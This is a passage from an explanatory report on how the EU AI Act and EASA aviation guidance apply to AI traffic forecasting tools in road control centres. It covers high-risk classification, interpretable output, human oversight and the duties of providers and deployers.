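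There is also little evidence that explanations help with diagnosis. The best example from a live system used a count of rule overrides, and simple comparisons between detectors may find most faults. If so, attribution would add little to either kind of decision. But the absence of explanations from live systems doesn't show that managers wouldn't benefit from them, because those systems were not set up to test this. A control centre could test it by timing how long managers take to confirm or dismiss a warning, with and without the name of the detector behind it.

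## What laws and safety guidance require

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets rules for AI according to the risk it poses. Its rules on interpretable output and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. It gives some duties to the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and others to the deployer, which uses it. For a traffic forecast, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer is the authority that runs the control centre. The Act covers AI sold or used in the EU, so it doesn't bind the Tennessee and Florida control centres described earlier.

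### Road traffic as critical infrastructure

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's preamble, explains that these systems are high-risk because a failure could endanger many people and seriously disrupt daily life.

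The EU amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component qualifies if it passes either of two tests:

- Purpose: its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Failure: its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

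According to the preamble to the amendments, AI has no safety function if it is intended only for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or service efficiency. Many traffic tools therefore don't meet the purpose test, but they may still meet the failure test.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) add the condition that a road traffic system is high-risk only if its user is a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems that a member state has identified as a critical entity, meaning an organisation that provides an essential service. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one control centre but not in another.

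Point 2 itself doesn't mention critical entities. The Commission derives this condition from the Act's definition of critical infrastructure, which refers to a separate directive. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a court could disagree with the Commission's reading.

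### Forecasts that only advise staff

The draft guidelines exclude AI from the high-risk class if it only supports, informs, organises or optimises. The closest road example is a platform that analyses live traffic data to improve flow, an example also given on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. The Commission considers the platform outside the high-risk class because it provides insights without directly triggering changes in traffic management that could affect safety.

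Two of the electricity examples resemble traffic forecasting even more closely. One system forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals under human supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead people and affect grid stability, but finds no direct link between the system and potential harm. The other system warns a grid control centre of impending outages so an operator can act. It is also outside the class, because it only adds to the operator's options and a false warning doesn't cause an outage.

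These examples suggest that most advisory traffic forecasts are exempt, but the draft is inconsistent enough that a vendor and a regulator could each find an example to support their side. It counts a translation tool for control centre staff and drivers as high-risk, although such a tool controls nothing. Of two systems that detect anomalies in grid data, it includes the one that supports decisions about critical functions but excludes the one that flags anomalies for an operator to check.

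A tool's purpose may therefore matter as much as whether a person makes the final decision. If a European control centre used a model like the one in Florida that warns staff of secondary crashes, the model would only inform them, but it would seem to pass the purpose test because it would be meant to prevent injuries. The Commission might still exclude it, because the draft focuses on protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity. *Recital 55* also covers systems that directly protect people's health and safety.

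The failure test is harder to apply to advice. If a congestion forecast misses a queue, staff may not post a warning and a driver may crash into the last vehicle. Whether the forecast's failure endangered that driver depends on how direct the link between the failure and the crash has to be. The grid examples suggest that the Commission would consider this link too weak, at least where staff have cameras and other ways of noticing the queue. Under the draft, it also matters whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

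A system's intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If a brochure promotes a forecast as a way to prevent pile-ups, a contract clause that rules out safety uses isn't enough to exclude them from the intended purpose.

Article 6 of the Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a preparatory task. A provider who relies on this exemption has to document the reasons. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than the narrow supporting tasks the exemption covers.

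Under the current texts, a forecast sold for managing congestion and shown only to staff is probably not high-risk, but one sold for preventing crashes might be, even if staff make every decision.

### Interpretable output

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It doesn't name a method such as SHAP, set a minimum level of fidelity, or define "interpret". A traffic manager can understand that a forecast of 50 km/h means slow traffic without knowing why the model produced it. But if interpreting a forecast includes judging whether to believe it, the manager may also need to know why the model produced it.

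The article is more specific about the instructions that come with the system. They must describe:

- the accuracy that users can expect, how the provider measured it and any known circumstances that could affect it
- where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output
- the human oversight measures, including technical features that make the output easier to interpret.

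The accuracy requirement could be the most useful to a control centre. In an earlier invented example, a 90% prediction interval contained the measured speed only 60% of the time in peak hours. A provider who knew this would have to disclose it. The explanation requirement is weaker, because "where applicable" seems to allow a system with no explanation feature. If a system has one, the instructions have to describe it correctly, so a vendor shouldn't present attention weights as the reasons for a forecast.

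### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table lists what overseers should be able to do under the article, with examples from a traffic control centre.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | Know that forecasts are less reliable after a crash, and recognise a frozen detector |
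| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Practise on past forecasts that turned out wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether 50 km/h is the average over the next 15 minutes or the lowest speed |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Remove a queue warning when a camera shows traffic flowing freely |
| Stop the system safely | Take over the signs without suddenly removing warnings near a queue |

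An explanation can help with the first three, but the article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what overseers might use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person doesn't necessarily have to approve every decision. For signs that change as often as those on Interstate 24, alarms for unusual limits and a way to take control would be more realistic than approving each change.

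Stopping such a system takes some planning. If signs before a queue show 50, 40 and 30 mph, switching them all off would remove the warning just when drivers need it. Holding the current limits for a few minutes while staff take over would usually be safer.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, here the road authority. The authority must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. It is responsible for the input data it controls, which could include data from its own detectors. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to safety, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

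### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. It excludes systems listed under point 2 of Annex III, so it doesn't cover road traffic. A driver diverted onto a longer route could not use it to ask the control centre for an explanation. The same seems true of a driver fined for breaking a speed limit set by such a system, although other laws might let the driver challenge the fine.

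Traffic managers would gain little from this right in any case, because it belongs to the people affected by a decision, not to the staff who make it. The managers' claim to a usable explanation rests on Articles 13 and 14.

### Dates of application

The high-risk rules were due to apply to road traffic from 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

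| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Road traffic and other uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex III systems already in use before 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A road authority that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly before then. Forecasting models often need retraining, so the authority and its supplier must decide which updates count as significant. Replacing a linear model with a graph neural network looks like a design change, but retraining the same model on another month of data is less likely to be one.

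Providers and deployers of every AI system, including forecasts that only inform staff, already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since July 2026, the Act has made clear that they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The Commission also has to publish guidelines on how to apply Articles 13 and 14. Until it does, a control centre can't be sure how much explanation will be enough.

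### Aviation guidance

Aviation regulators have given more attention to the person who receives an explanation. The explainability section of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning treats explanations for operators in service separately from those for developers and investigators. For operators, it covers an explanation's relevance, level of detail and timing. For a queue forecast, one line that names a junction or detector would be relevant and short enough. It should appear with the forecast or on request, because an explanation that arrives after the sign has changed is useful only for a review.

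In a paper on its approach to AI, EASA asks for information that helps users, organisations and authorities understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. The level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs a workable role, with training, clear responsibility, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from a failure.

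EASA has begun to turn this approach into rules with its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025. The proposal offers technical guidance in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

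Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes how EASA's 2025 proposal classifies AI by its level of authority and adjusts the requirements to the possible effect on safety. This would suit traffic forecasting better than a single division between high-risk and other systems. A tool could face stricter requirements as it moved from showing a forecast to recommending a sign message and then to setting the sign itself. EASA's rules don't apply to roads, but a road authority could use the same scale when it buys software.

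### One forecasting tool, two uses

Suppose a control centre in the EU, whose road authority is a critical entity, buys the hypothetical speed model. The vendor sells the model for managing congestion. In the advisory version, staff see a forecast of 50 km/h and decide whether to warn drivers. In the automatic version, software switches on a queue warning whenever the forecast falls below 60 km/h.

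The advisory version is probably not high-risk, but the automatic version probably is, because a queue warning is meant to prevent crashes and no one checks it before drivers see it. The Commission's examples include AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights, but not warning signs. The table shows the duties that would follow once the high-risk rules apply.

| Duty | Advisory version | Automatic version |
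|---|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretable output and detailed instructions (Article 13) | No | Yes |
| Design for human oversight, including a safe stop (Article 14) | No | Yes |
| Trained overseers, monitoring and logs (Article 26) | No | Yes |
| Explanation for affected drivers (Article 86) | No | No |

Automation alone wouldn't make the tool high-risk. If the software used the forecast only to display journey times, its purpose would be to inform drivers, and a wrong figure would be unlikely to endanger anyone.

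A version that recommends the warning and waits for a manager to approve it is harder to classify. It doesn't change the sign by itself, but it has the same purpose as the automatic version. If managers approve nearly every recommendation within a second or two, requiring their approval adds little protection.

The control centre could also change the tool's legal status by buying the advisory version and connecting it to the signs, because this would change the tool's intended purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer who makes a system high-risk in this way takes on the provider's duties. The control centre would then be responsible for the instructions, the oversight features and the evidence of accuracy, even though another company had built the model. It should agree with the vendor beforehand who will supply these.

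The draft guidelines fit poorly with how people use explanations. Article 14 gives particular attention to over-reliance on systems that provide information or recommendations, but the guidelines would leave most advisory traffic tools outside its scope. The law would therefore require interpretable output for signs that change without anyone reading a forecast first, but not for forecasts that a manager has to accept or reject.

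A control centre can use its contract to close this gap. The draft guidelines recognise that buyers may ask for systems that meet the high-risk requirements even when the law doesn't require it. For an advisory forecast, the centre could require accuracy figures for peak hours and incidents, a list of known weaknesses, saved inputs for every forecast, and test results showing that any explanation matches what the model computes. Requiring these test results would go beyond Article 13, which sets no test of whether explanations match the model.
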